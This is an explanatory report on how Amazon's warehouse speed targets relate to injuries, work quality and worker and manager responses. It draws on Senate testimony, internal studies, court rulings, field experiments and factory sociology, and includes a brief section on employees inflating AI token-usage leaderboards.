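The analysts tried to account for injured people slowing down by looking for days when a warehouse had far more or far less work than expected from its staffing, the season and other known factors. On the busiest of these days, pickers worked about 20 units an hour faster than otherwise, and on the slackest, about 29 units slower. Because these changes in speed come from unexpected workload rather than workers' health, they are a fairer test of whether speed itself affects injuries.

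In that test, the safety advantage of faster work shrank by almost two thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Slowing pickers down by 10 units an hour added an estimated 0.14 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.31 to +0.58. The interval is too wide to rule out a large benefit from slowing down. If the effect grows in proportion, slowing pickers down by 50 units an hour could prevent up to 1.6 injuries per 100 workers a year or add up to 2.9, compared with a recordable rate of 5.4 for most of 2020.

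The test also cannot detect damage that takes months to build up, because it compares single days. Unusually busy days may be more dangerous for other reasons, such as crowded floors, or may look safer than they are if workers delay reporting injuries until work slows down. The targets presumably stayed the same on these days, so the test measures the effect of more work, not of the threat of discipline.

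A table in Core AI's appendix gives the abandoned plan some support. Pickers with longer gaps between containers had fewer recordable injuries after the usual adjustments, but stowers with longer gaps had more. These correlations conflict and have the same weaknesses as the comparison of fast and slow workers, which would have been a good reason to hold the trial. By randomly assigning longer gaps to some stations, Amazon could have changed the pace without changing who was working, which neither Soteria nor Core AI was able to do.

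### A fast worker and a high target

Fast workers can be safer than slow ones even if every increase in the target leads to more injuries. Suppose that half the pickers in a warehouse are comfortable at 300 items an hour and the other half at 220. Each group has 4 injuries per 100 workers a year at its comfortable pace, and one more for every 10 items an hour above that pace.

With a target of 260, the stronger group works at 300 and has 4 injuries per 100 workers. The weaker group has to work 40 items above its comfortable pace to reach 260, and has 8. An analyst who compares the groups would find, as Core AI did, that the faster workers have half the injury rate. If the manager raises the target to 320, the rate rises to 6 in the stronger group and 14 in the weaker group, so the average rises from 6 to 10.

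The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Soteria and Core AI can both be right about their data. A manager who sets targets needs to know how injuries change when the same people have to work faster, whereas Core AI mainly compared different people with each other.

Some of the objections to Soteria are valid. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI who testified for Amazon in a Washington State case, said that Soteria had not controlled for all the other factors that could produce the same pattern. He also disputed that pausing discipline had caused injuries to fall. He is right that Soteria did not prove this, because many changes came at once.

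The Senate HELP Committee replies that Core AI reviewed only the plan to slow down the robots, not Soteria's earlier recommendations on discipline and leave. That is a fair answer to Amazon's claim that Core AI refuted all of Soteria, but it doesn't strengthen Soteria's evidence.

The Committee also objects to the idea of frailty, because ergonomics is supposed to fit the job to the person. That is a sound principle of job design but not a valid criticism of the statistics, since an analyst has to allow for differences between people whatever the company owes them. Even if a job injures only its weaker workers when they try to keep up, it is still dangerous for them.

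Frailty also affects Soteria's results. If frail people are slower, they get more write-ups as well as more injuries, so write-ups would be associated with a higher risk of injury even if they did no harm. But frailty doesn't easily explain why injuries fell in 2020. Amazon hired heavily that spring, which should have raised the injury rate because, as Core AI noted, new workers are injured more often. Some improvement in conditions probably outweighed that effect.

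In 2022, an internal study by an Amazon business intelligence team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in robotic warehouses, but a weak one or none in several other types of building. An Amazon witness called the result unreliable because the team had not accounted for changes over time or for workers' experience. Project Elderwand, another internal study, examined repeated lifting and found that the risk of back injury rises with the number of items a worker picks in a shift.

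### Robots, pace and two kinds of injury

Robots change the pace of work for a whole building, so they offer another way to study how pace affects injuries. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injuries in warehouses with and without robots. According to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, the study used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Warehouses with robots had 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones.

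George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* defines severe injuries as those that cause people to miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries, mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, can hurt for a long time and may put someone on lighter duties, but they do not keep people off work.

This is likely because robots take over the long walks and some of the heavy lifting, while the remaining workers repeat a smaller set of movements faster. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to pace. The increase was sharpest around Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, when the robots were the same but the workload was heavier. In online posts the researchers analyzed, workers in robotic warehouses described the job as less exhausting, but some reported pick rates two or three times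 as high as in traditional warehouses.

Still, busy seasons also bring longer hours and new staff, and robotic warehouses differ from traditional ones in much more than pace. The Strategic Organizing Center's figures show another possible cause of the split between severe and non-severe injuries. These figures give recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers at Amazon's warehouses for small and medium-sized items.

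| Year | Warehouses | Lost time | Light duty | All recordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Robotic | 6.4 | 1.5 | 8.9 |
| 2018 | Traditional | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 2019 | Robotic | 4.6 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| 2019 | Traditional | 3.7 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | Robotic | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | Traditional | 2.3 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

Between 2018 and 2019, lost-time injuries in robotic warehouses fell by 1.8, light-duty injuries rose by 1.8, and the total stayed the same. Around this time, Amazon was creating light-duty jobs for people who were too badly hurt to do their normal work. An injury that would once have kept a worker at home could now count as less severe because the worker had been given one of these jobs. If robotic warehouses adopted this policy sooner or more widely, it would account for part of both the fall in severe injuries and the rise in non-severe ones.

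In these unadjusted figures, robotic warehouses had more lost-time injuries than traditional ones in 2018 and 2019, but fewer in 2020. The 40 percent reduction that Burtch and colleagues report therefore depends on how they adjusted for other differences between the buildings. Robotic warehouses also had 44 percent more total recordable injuries than traditional ones in 2019, but only about 15 percent more in 2020, when Amazon suspended discipline for most of the year. This narrowing is what one would expect if pressure contributed to injuries in robotic warehouses, though other changes in 2020 could also have contributed to it.

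Published claims about robots and safety conflict partly because they cover different years and use different definitions. Engadget reports that journalists at Reveal found 50 percent more serious injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its other warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15 percent fewer recordable injuries and 18 percent fewer lost-time injuries than its non-robotic sites. Both claims can be true, but Amazon's comparison doesn't account for the kinds of goods each site handles or how hard people there have to work.

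### Piece rates in other industries

Piece rates are a way to study pressure for speed outside Amazon. As early as 1776, Adam Smith wrote that workmen on generous piece rates tend to overwork and ruin their health within a few years.

*Piece rates and their effects on health and safety* (Johansson, Rask and Stenberg, 2010) reviewed 31 studies, 27 of which reported some harm, but cautioned that this does not prove causation. *Piece rates and workplace injury* (Bender, Green and Heywood, 2012) used survey data from several European countries and found that workers on piece rates were about five percentage points more likely to be injured. The difference remained after adjusting for hazards and other job characteristics.

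The link appears across industries, so it is less likely to be explained by something peculiar to Amazon's records. But people who choose piece rates may be more willing to take risks, and employers may use piece rates more in jobs that are already dangerous. Piece rates also give every worker a reason to hurry, whereas Amazon's write-ups mainly threaten the slowest.

### How strong is the causal evidence?

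Strong evidence would come from changing the target for some randomly chosen workers and following their injuries for months. None of these studies did this, but the grades below use such an experiment as the standard.

| Claim | Evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's changes in 2020, taken together, reduced injuries | Moderate | Sudden, large fall that Walmart did not share |
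| The pause in speed discipline reduced injuries | Weak | Several other changes within weeks |
| A write-up raises the worker's own risk | Weak | Pain can lead to both the write-up and the injury |
| Faster work raises the same person's risk | Weak to moderate | Studies of lifting and robots support it, but Core AI's test of unusual days found no clear effect |
| Paying by the piece raises injuries | Moderate | Many studies agree, but few can rule out selection |
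| A higher warehouse target raises injuries | Plausible, not directly tested | No study had data on targets and injuries for the same workers |

### The Washington State case

Washington State has tried to establish the link between pace and injury in a legal proceeding, and has lost so far. Its Department of Labor & Industries issued four citations against Amazon in 2021 and 2022 over warehouses in DuPont and Kent and a delivery station in Sumner. The DuPont citation alleged "a direct connection" between Amazon's monitoring and discipline and musculoskeletal disorders. *Department's Opposition to Motion to Stay Abatement*, the state's filing about the Kent warehouse, also objected to the pace that Amazon expected.

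Amazon appealed to the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals. According to The Columbian, it argued that its employees work at a comfortable pace, its injury rates were improving and the state had measured the risk incorrectly. In July 2024, after a yearlong hearing, Judge Stephen Pfeifer ruled for the company. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Amazon said he had vacated all the main citations in the case and found too little evidence that the pace of work was hazardous. Washington Retail's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), a summary by a retail trade association, adds that he saw no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs.

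The ruling deserves weight because the judge heard witnesses from both sides, including Nichols, under cross-examination. But it decided only whether the state had proved that particular jobs at three sites were hazardous. The state's failure to prove this does not settle how a higher or lower target would affect injuries elsewhere.

The board upheld the ruling in October 2024. According to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), the board found that Amazon had neither created a dangerous environment nor increased its workers' risk of injury. In December 2024 the Senate HELP Committee wrote that the state planned to appeal. It is unclear whether a court has since reviewed the decision.

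## What happens to quality when workers are judged on speed?

A scanner can record some mistakes, such as a scan of the wrong item, but not how carefully someone lifts a box. Amazon counts these mistakes as well as the items each worker handles. If counting mistakes were enough to offset the pressure for speed, accuracy in Amazon's warehouses should hold up even when workers hurry.

Experiments elsewhere suggest that the effect on quality depends largely on whether the employer can trace a mistake to the person who made it. When the employer can't, workers who earn more for speed tend to make more mistakes. Amazon can trace some errors, which probably protects accuracy better than it protects the quality of work that isn't recorded.

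### Amazon's error count

Amazon disciplines workers for errors through a separate procedure, the Structured Quality Performance Review, which the Senate HELP Committee describes as similar to the one for slow work. The daily spreadsheet that managers use to track cost per unit also has a tab listing each worker's number and rate of "defects". At one warehouse, managers projected workers' names, their error rates and the estimated cost of those errors to the company on a giant screen. Amazon told France's data protection authority that it monitors 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*.

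Some workers told the Senate HELP Committee that speed mattered more than doing the job correctly. One said that managers did not watch for people doing the job incorrectly and were "more concerned with who is making rate". Another said that managers approach slow workers regardless of how safely they work or how many errors they make.

These accounts came from volunteers, but some of the routines the Committee documented support them. One form in Apollo, the program for auditing slow workers, includes a check on whether the worker takes less than one second to read the screen and identify the number of items, which leaves little time to notice a misreading. Amazon's gift policy forbids prizes for either speed or accuracy, but workers described contests that rewarded speed.

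Amazon can punish errors and still leave many workers with a reason to hurry. In a hypothetical example, a picker saves one second per item by not checking it, and goes from 300 items an hour to 327. If errors double from one to two per thousand items, the picker makes three or four more of them in a ten-hour shift. Someone close to the bottom five percent on speed, but with a good error record, may decide the extra speed is worth the extra errors. A fast but careless colleague has a reason to slow down and check. If the speed and error reviews each punish only the worst few workers, people have a reason to be just good enough on both, and accuracy could settle well below what customers want.

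Error rates from before and after a change in the target would show whether judging workers on speed affects quality. The Senate HELP Committee describes the defects tab but does not give its figures. Error rates from 2020 would not isolate the effect of speed targets, because Amazon suspended write-ups for errors and for slow work on the same day.

### Scans less than 1.25 seconds apart

Amazon's French warehouses used an indicator called "Stow Machine Gun" to flag work that was too fast. It recorded an error whenever a stower scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon said it wanted workers to inspect each item properly before storing it and to take enough time to reach and twist safely. According to Wolters Kluwer, Amazon also argued that a shorter interval was statistically likely to mean a safety risk or an inventory error, since a stower has to scan both the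 item and its location.

At the threshold of one scan every 1.25 seconds, a stower would scan 2,880 items an hour, roughly ten times the rate that American stowers told the Senate HELP Committee Amazon expects. The indicator therefore detects bursts of scanning. A stower who scans five items one second apart and then spends 56 seconds putting them away gets four errors despite averaging 12 seconds an item, while one who rushes every item in eight seconds gets none.

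Catching bursts helps find misplaced stock, because a stower who scans several items at once can easily put one in the wrong place. The indicator is much less useful for Amazon's other stated purposes. A stower can twist badly all day at eight seconds an item without triggering it, and can avoid an error by pausing briefly without looking at the item.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, objected to the fast-scan indicator on privacy grounds, not because it doubted that it worked. In December 2023, it fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), Amazon needed precise monitoring to ensure quality and safety, but it already had many other indicators for this, and the fast-scan indicator let it track every act of storage to the nearest second. The fine also covered two measures of scanner inactivity, keeping detailed records for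 31 days, and failings in video surveillance.

Amazon promised to drop the fast-scan indicator but also appealed and won on this point. On December 23, 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the indicators of fast scans and inactivity were lawful. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the court found that they did not exceed what the company's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' privacy and working conditions. Keeping the indicators for 31 days did break European data protection law, and the court reduced the fine to €15 million. It is unclear whether Amazon has brought the fast-scan indicator back.

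PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* quotes the court's view that the indicator signals a "particularly short, possibly abnormal, interval of time" so that Amazon can find and correct errors. The court concluded that the indicator does not constrain how fast employees work. That helped Amazon's case, but it also means that the indicator does not relieve pressure for speed. A stower with an expected takt time of 12 seconds has a reason to work faster than that, and the indicator only discourages intervals below 1.25 seconds.

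### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

The effect of speed incentives on quality is hard to measure because workers may take more care when they know someone is checking their work. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided this problem by inspecting in secret. Between 2009 and 2012, they studied 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, China, in jobs such as packing clocks and assembling clock parts. The factories counted what each worker produced but checked the quality of at most 5 percent of it, and they did not record whose work they checked. The researchers' inspectors examined every piece out of the workers' sight and knew who had made it.

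Each experiment lasted about three days. After a baseline round, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every piece above an hourly target. The others got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round, the two groups swapped. The target averaged 24 percent above normal output, and the bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay.

Workers produced about 16 percent more with the bonus than with encouragement alone, and their defect rate was 72 percent higher. The evidence that defects rose is more reliable than the estimate of how much. Workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hourly records, which makes percentage changes unstable. In simple averages, they made 1.2 percent of all possible mistakes with encouragement and 1.6 percent with the bonus, an increase of only a third, and the difference was marginally significant. The 72 percent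 figure comes from comparing each worker's defect rate with and without the bonus, which is a fairer test, and the researchers found a similar pattern when they analyzed the defect rate in other ways.

The bonus still increased the number of good pieces. If each piece allows one possible mistake, 100 pieces with 1.2 defects become 116 pieces with about 1.9. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the employer gains unless a defect costs more than 20 times what an extra piece earns. A badly packed clock probably doesn't cost that much. In a warehouse, a misplaced item could delay an order, make another worker search for it and lead to a refund, so the same calculation might give a different result.

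The results also depended on how the factories normally paid people. Among workers on a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 percent and nearly doubled the defect rate. Among those already on piece rates, it raised output by less than 4 percent, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suspect that the piece-rate workers were already working close to their limit. If so, their quality may have suffered long before the experiment began, so the result does not show that piece rates are harmless.

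Amazon's warehouse workers partly resemble both groups, since they earn an hourly wage but already work under pressure for speed. The experiment therefore can't predict how many more errors they would make if Amazon raised its targets. It was also very short, and workers probably saw the bonus as a one-time chance to earn extra, which may have made them more willing to neglect quality than they would be over a year.

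Faster work did not always lower quality. The letter of encouragement raised output by about 9 percent over the baseline without a detectable increase in defects. The workers could apparently speed up without becoming less careful, as a picker can when the target leaves more time per item than careful lifting requires. They sacrificed quality only when they were paid for each additional piece but not for careful work.

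### Who sees the mistake, and who pays for it

Quality held up in several other experiments, and Hong and colleagues think this is partly because employers could observe it. Hossain and List (2012) tested a bonus for quantity in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no sign that quality suffered. Those tasks differed from the ones Hong and colleagues studied, so visibility may not be the only reason.

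Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) found a similar contrast within a single job. They paid reviewers at an economics journal to submit their reports before a deadline, and the reports arrived sooner. The reviewers' recommendations to the editor, who knows their names, did not change in quality, but their reports to the papers' authors, who do not know their names, became slightly shorter. The same payment covered both, but reviewers had less of a reputation to lose with the authors.

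Inspection can therefore protect quality even if no money depends on it, provided that workers know about it and the inspector can tell whose work is whose. In Fujian, the inspectors could tell whose work was whose, but the inspections were deliberately kept secret from the workers. Hong and colleagues recommend that employers who can't reward every part of a job should at least observe the unrewarded parts, and perhaps publicize the results. The warehouse that projected error rates on a giant screen did both. But publicity can humiliate people. A worker there told the Senate HELP Committee that angry managers would tell people how much money they had cost the company and that they didn't deserve a raise.

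The economist Edward Lazear (2000) studied what happened when Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields, began to pay installers for each windshield instead of by the hour. It is one of the best-known studies of piece rates, but Hong and colleagues point out that Safelite's installers had to redo defective windshields at their own cost.

That rule greatly reduces the incentive to hurry. Suppose a careful installation takes an hour and hurrying saves ten minutes, but each failed job takes the installer another unpaid hour. Hurrying then raises hourly earnings only if it causes fewer than one in six jobs to fail. Because installers' earnings depend on both quality and speed, Safelite's experience is weak evidence about employers who reward speed and bear the cost of mistakes themselves.

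A warehouse worker who picks the wrong item does not pay for the return, and is penalized only if Amazon traces the mistake and counts it toward a write-up. Amazon can trace a wrong scan fairly easily because the scan is recorded with a name and a time. Damage is harder to trace, because the stower, the picker, the packer or the driver may have broken the cup a customer receives.

### Work that no scan records

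A stower can also slow the warehouse down without making an error. Suppose the stower saves two seconds by pushing an item in behind several others, and a picker later needs five extra seconds to dig it out. The warehouse loses three seconds, but the stower's rate goes up and the picker's goes down. The problem would not show up in a count of misplaced items, because the item is in the right place. One of Amazon's 43 quality indicators may cover untidy containers, but CNIL's summary does not list them all.

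Helping a colleague can also lower a worker's rate. A stower with a rate of 250 units an hour who stops for five minutes to help someone scans about 21 fewer units. One such stop hardly matters over a week, but 20 minutes of help in every shift would reduce the stower's rate by almost 4 percent if the system counted the time as work. A worker near the bottom of the ranking may not be able to risk that drop.

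Amazon's relative threshold adds to the problem. In a group of 60 workers, the slowest five percent are three people. If someone helps one of them speed up enough to leave the bottom three, another worker takes that place, possibly the helper.

Reporting a hazard, such as a box in a walkway, interrupts a worker's scanning and mostly benefits whoever might have tripped. Amazon's rules let a manager exempt the time spent reporting, but workers have to trust the manager to do so.

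These predictions are based on the incentives, not on measurements of what warehouse workers do, and many people help their colleagues even when it hurts their own numbers. Amazon could test the prediction about stowing if its records link each item to the person who stowed it and to the time the next picker took to retrieve it. Hazard reports would be harder to interpret, since a building could have few reports because it is safe or because people there have stopped reporting.

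## How do workers respond to rates and idle-time limits?

Workers can satisfy a rate system by working faster, but they can also skip safety steps to save time, try to get easier work, falsify records or agree with colleagues to hold the pace down. Some of these responses increase the number of items shipped, while others change only the recorded rate.

The evidence on how workers respond is uneven. Most of what is known about Amazon's workers comes from people who volunteered to talk to the Senate HELP Committee. The best observations of gaming come from twentieth-century factories, where sociologists took jobs on the shop floor and watched their colleagues.

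| Response | Effect on the number | Effect on the work | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working faster | Rate rises | More items handled | Experiment and company data |
| Skipping a safety step | Rate rises | More items, less protection | Interviews |
| Delaying a toilet break | Idle time falls | A few more minutes at the station | Interviews |
| Keeping a private time log | Managers may excuse more idle time | Almost none | Two interviews |
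| Choosing easy work | One person's rate rises | Harder work left to others | Observation in a factory |
| Falsifying entries | Rate rises or looks steadier | None | Observation in factories |
| Holding output down | Rate stays below what is possible | Fewer items, more slack | Observation in factories |
| Protesting together | No direct effect | May change the rules | Public record of union drives |
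| Quitting | Average may rise if slow workers leave | Lost experience | Anecdote |

### Going faster and leaving things out

People speed up when they have a reason to, as the factory workers in Fujian did for a bonus and Amazon's pickers did on unexpectedly busy days. The only evidence on the effect of threatening discipline is personal accounts. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that managers came by practically every hour to demand a higher rate.

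Pressure can also fail to make workers faster. The St. Louis packer who had 37 seconds for each box returned to full duty after a work injury, just as the busiest season began. She took painkillers every few hours but was still far below her target. Managers spoke to her about it several times.

Interviewees described skipping safety steps in more detail than any other response. Amazon tells workers to use a step stool for high shelves, but several said they were afraid to take the time. Suppose a stower has a target of 250 units an hour, or 14.4 seconds per item, and one item in ten requires a stool that takes ten seconds to fetch. If the stower was just meeting the target without the stool, using it lowers the rate to about 234, a drop that someone near the bottom of the ranking may not be able to risk.

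Lifting heavy items safely is harder still, because it takes a second person. Amazon requires at least two people to lift anything between 50 and 100 pounds, but a colleague who helps may accrue idle time for it. Several workers said nobody was available. One woman asked for help with a 90-pound item stuck in a conveyor belt. She said she was told that the warehouse did not do team lifts and that she should hurry up. She lifted it alone and suffered three bulging discs and four dislocated ribs.

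Sometimes workers skip safe techniques without deciding to. One man told the Committee that the timer counting up on his screen made it almost impossible to keep his mind on his "power zone", the area close to the body where Amazon teaches people to lift. He knew the technique and meant to use it.

These people all blamed the rate, and they may be right, but workers also skip step stools in workplaces without rates because fetching one is a nuisance. Counting how often the same people used a stool before and during the 2020 suspension of discipline would have helped separate the two causes.

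### Toilet breaks and private clocks

A toilet break lowers a worker's rate only slightly but can use up much of the idle time allowed in a shift. At 250 units an hour, a ten-minute trip means about 42 fewer items, less than 2 percent of a shift's output. But one worker told the Senate HELP Committee that her warehouse gives a written warning to anyone with more than 30 minutes of time off task in a shift. One trip would use up a third of that allowance, and she said conveyor breakdowns and conversations with managers also count against it.

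A manager can excuse time spent going to the restroom, but the manager in DuPont excused only the walk there and back, so waiting for a scheduled break is safer. The Committee cites nine interviews for its finding that workers are afraid to use the restroom. The interviews show that the fear exists in some warehouses, but not how many workers put off going.

A few workers keep their own records. One uses a timer on a watch, and another carries a notebook. The records help because a manager may ask about a gap long after it happened, when the worker is unlikely to remember what they were doing. In the spreadsheet of disciplinary actions that Amazon gave the Committee, two workers heard about the consequences more than ten days after the shift.

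Workers who keep a private log of their idle time do this extra bookkeeping because the system records that scanning stopped but not why. They use the log to try to persuade a manager to exempt idle time that had a good reason, which may make the official record more accurate. Keeping the log doesn't change the pace or the scans.

### Easy work and false entries

How much a worker can gain by choosing easy items depends on who assigns the work. In a robotic warehouse, the software sends the container and shows the picker which item to take, so the picker has little choice. Machinists in older factories had more freedom, and sociologists observed them using it.

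*Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019) reviews several of these studies. The best known is by Donald Roy, who worked as a machinist in an American steel-processing mill for 11 months in the mid-1940s during his doctorate. Some jobs in the mill paid by the hour and others by the piece, and Roy noticed that operators switched between them depending on which paid better.

The studies also describe two ways of misreporting when work was done. Some workers stockpiled finished pieces and recorded them later, when they would earn a better rate. Others booked jobs late so that the people on the next shift had a head start on their quota. The pieces were real in both cases, so counting them would not have revealed the misreporting.

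A barcode scanner prevents much of this by recording the time of every scan, but idle time is easier to manipulate than rate. Under the rule Amazon described in 2020, time off task began to count after five minutes without a scan, so someone who scanned one item every four minutes would never have accumulated any. But that person would have scanned only 15 items an hour and come last in almost any ranking. Workers therefore find it harder to cheat both measures together than either one alone.

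Well-documented cases of faked scans in warehouses are hard to find, perhaps because faking is rare or perhaps only because workers who do it keep quiet. A good reason to expect faking to be rare is that a scan usually needs a real item with a barcode. To fake 30 extra picks an hour, a picker needs 30 items and somewhere to put them, and afterward the stock records won't match the shelves.

### A leaderboard that was cheap to cheat

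Amazon has recently tracked its office staff with a metric that is much easier to inflate than a warehouse rate. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* (May 2026) that the company wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. Earlier that year, it had begun to track employees' token consumption on internal leaderboards. Tokens are the units of data that AI models process, so the leaderboards measured how much employees used AI rather than what they achieved with it.

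Amazon had also introduced MeshClaw, a tool for creating AI agents that carry out tasks for employees. Some employees said colleagues were running these agents on needless tasks to raise their token counts. Amazon had told staff it would not use the counts in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were watching the counts anyway.

These sources were unnamed people talking about their colleagues. 404 Media later obtained stronger evidence when some employees admitted to its reporter that they themselves had cheated. One had cheated after management complained that they weren't using AI enough. None of this shows how common the practice was. Amazon said that MeshClaw helped thousands of employees automate repetitive tasks every day.

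On May 29, Amazon shut down one of the leaderboards, KiroRank, which one or more employees had built. The company told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was a beta version that only some staff used. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing*, which summarizes a further Financial Times report, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told employees that the leaderboard was well meant but had led people to inflate their usage, which cost the company money. In its internal announcement, Amazon instead said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI.

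No employee is reported to have faced dismissal for a low token count, so the formal incentive was much weaker than a warehouse write-up, but it still led to outright faking. An agent can consume tokens all night on a pointless task while the employee does something else and Amazon pays the bill. A picker who wants a higher count has to handle more items, and so is more likely to save time by going without the stool or a second person's help. How easy a number is to fake may matter as much as the size of the reward for raising it.

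### Why machinists held back

Pressure for output can also lead workers to produce less than they could. In a 1952 article, later translated into French (Roy, 2000), Roy found that his work group in a machine shop restricted production "day in and day out". The operators kept to a "bogey", an informal ceiling on output, and held back in other ways too.

Piece-rate pay was supposed to make it irrational for workers to limit their output, since each additional piece earned them more money. Pendleton and colleagues explain that workers gave up immediate earnings to keep the piece rate favorable. They expected that if they earned too much, management would decide the job was too easy and lower the rate. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Good performance today raises what the employer demands later, so workers have a reason to hide how fast they can work.

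In an invented example, a machinist earns 10 cents a piece and makes 100 pieces a day, for $10. At full pace he could make 130 and earn $13. If he does so for 20 working days, he gains $60. Management then notices and cuts the rate to 7.7 cents, so he has to work at full pace to earn about the same $10 he used to earn comfortably. If he goes back to 100 pieces, he earns $7.70 a day, $2.30 less than before the cut, and loses the $60 he gained in just over five weeks.

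Holding back therefore makes sense for someone who expects to stay and believes the employer will use past output to set future terms. A machinist who plans to leave next month, or whose employer has credibly promised never to cut the price, is better off taking the $60. American workers had reason to doubt such promises. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (1942) discussed limits on output together with employers' record of cutting rates and speeding up work.

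A ceiling on output also works only if everyone keeps to it. If ten people do the same job and one of them makes 130 pieces, management learns what is possible for all ten, and the other nine lose money through no choice of their own. They therefore have a reason to pressure the fast worker to slow down.

Pendleton and colleagues give two more reasons why workers held back. Working below capacity left slack in case production changed and a job became harder. People also tend to feel a loss at least twice as strongly as an equal gain, so a worker used to $10 a day may care more about the possible cut than about the extra $3. In another form of holding back, "goldbricking", workers took it easy once they had earned enough and the next target looked out of reach, because more effort would not have paid off.

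Roy also saw behavior that fear of a cut does not explain. Some operators worked fast for no apparent financial reason, some treated the quota as a game, and some slowed down even when it was safe to earn more. About 30 years later, the sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job in the same machine shop and also found workers absorbed in "making out", or getting the most from the incentive system. He argued that by playing this game, workers tacitly accepted the system's rules and helped to keep it going, even while they manipulated it.

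Roy and Burawoy saw these practices themselves, so their evidence is better than interview recollections, but they studied only one shop. The British sociologist Tom Lupton observed a garment maker and an electrical components firm and found such manipulation in only one of them, so piece rates evidently do not always lead workers to limit their output.

### What ranking changes

Amazon's system had a ratchet too, at least before the pandemic, when it set the target at the 25th percentile of rates over the previous five weeks. If everyone in a building sped up by 10 percent, a target of 250 would become 275 five weeks later. But one picker among hundreds hardly affects their own future target by going faster, so they have much less reason to hold back than a machinist whose job management might retime.

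Managers can still press individual workers to keep getting faster. A worker told the Senate HELP Committee that those who hit the target are then pushed "to beat your best number". The Committee also says that working faster brings no bonus or better chance of promotion. If so, fast pickers lose nothing by settling at a comfortable pace, whereas Roy's machinists gave up money to do it. Slow pickers who ease off risk missing the target.

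Suppose that 100 people do the same job and the slowest five are eligible for a write-up. If all 100 speed up or slow down by 10 percent, the same five are still at risk, but everyone has an easier day at the slower pace. As a group, the workers would be better off agreeing to go slowly.

Such an agreement would be hard to keep. Suppose the six slowest workers handle 180, 185, 190, 195, 200 and 205 units an hour. The one at 195 can get out of the bottom five by speeding up less than 6 percent, to 206. That puts the worker at 205 in the bottom five, who then has to speed up too, and so on. An operator in the machine shop who broke the ceiling risked his own piece rate, but under a ranking the harm falls on someone else. The workers near the bottom, who most need the agreement, also have the strongest reason to break it.

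Fast colleagues also can't help the five slowest workers by slowing down a little, because the same five people would still rank at the bottom. A fast colleague could help only by slowing down enough to take one of the bottom five places.

Amazon's 2020 document eased this conflict with an extra condition, that a worker's actual rate also had to be at most half the expected rate. With an expected rate of 250, anyone above 125 was safe, whatever their rank, so a whole group could be safe at once without anyone pushing a coworker down.

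Even this condition may have depended partly on the group. If Amazon was still calculating the expected rate from recent weeks, a general speed-up would have raised the cutoff. If the expected rate rose from 250 to 275, for example, half of it would rise from 125 to 137.5, and a worker at 130 could become eligible for a write-up without slowing down. If Amazon has since dropped the condition, workers today can judge their risk of a write-up only by their rank.

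### Organizing and leaving

Workers who cannot informally keep to a slower pace can still try to change the rules together. According to the Senate HELP Committee, concerns about unsafe conditions were the basis of union drives at Amazon warehouses in New York, Kentucky, Florida, Alabama and Missouri. The drives are public record, but people join unions for many reasons, so the drives alone do not show how much the rates contributed. Amazon calls the Committee's main premise "fundamentally flawed" and says its injury rates have fallen while its deliveries have become faster.

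When workers are ranked against each other, organizing has an advantage over an informal agreement to go slowly, which can fail as soon as the most worried worker speeds up. If a union negotiated a fixed minimum rate to replace penalties for the slowest five percent, nobody would have to work faster than a colleague to be safe.

Other workers leave. One in Indiana told the Committee that Amazon's approach was to "get you in, wear you out, get you out". That is one person's judgment, and it doesn't show how often people quit because of the pace rather than the pay, the hours or a better job elsewhere.

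Departures can also raise the average rate without anyone working faster. If the five slowest of 100 workers quit because they can't keep up, the average for the remaining 95 is higher than it was for all 100. The speed review does not cover the replacements at first, so for a while the slowest five percent must come from those 95. People who were safe the week before are now at risk and have to choose among the same responses.

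## How do managers respond to the numbers they are judged on?

Supervisors in Amazon's warehouses have their own targets for the pace of their teams and the cost of each package. Safety staff say they face similar pressure over the number of injuries. Managers can meet such targets by improving the work, but they can also push their staff harder or change what gets recorded.

### Targets for supervisors

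The daily spreadsheet that managers use to track cost per unit also lists the site's goals, many of which come from Amazon's central databases. A dashboard compares these goals with the day's rates and takt times. A supervisor told the Senate HELP Committee that if a site misses its goals, its managers have to explain the shortfall to site and regional leaders.

In several warehouses, supervisors must audit their slowest workers. One supervisor said she had to do a certain number a day. Another called the audits "part of our non-negotiables every day" and said her own managers confronted her if she skipped them. The Committee could not determine how many warehouses require such audits.

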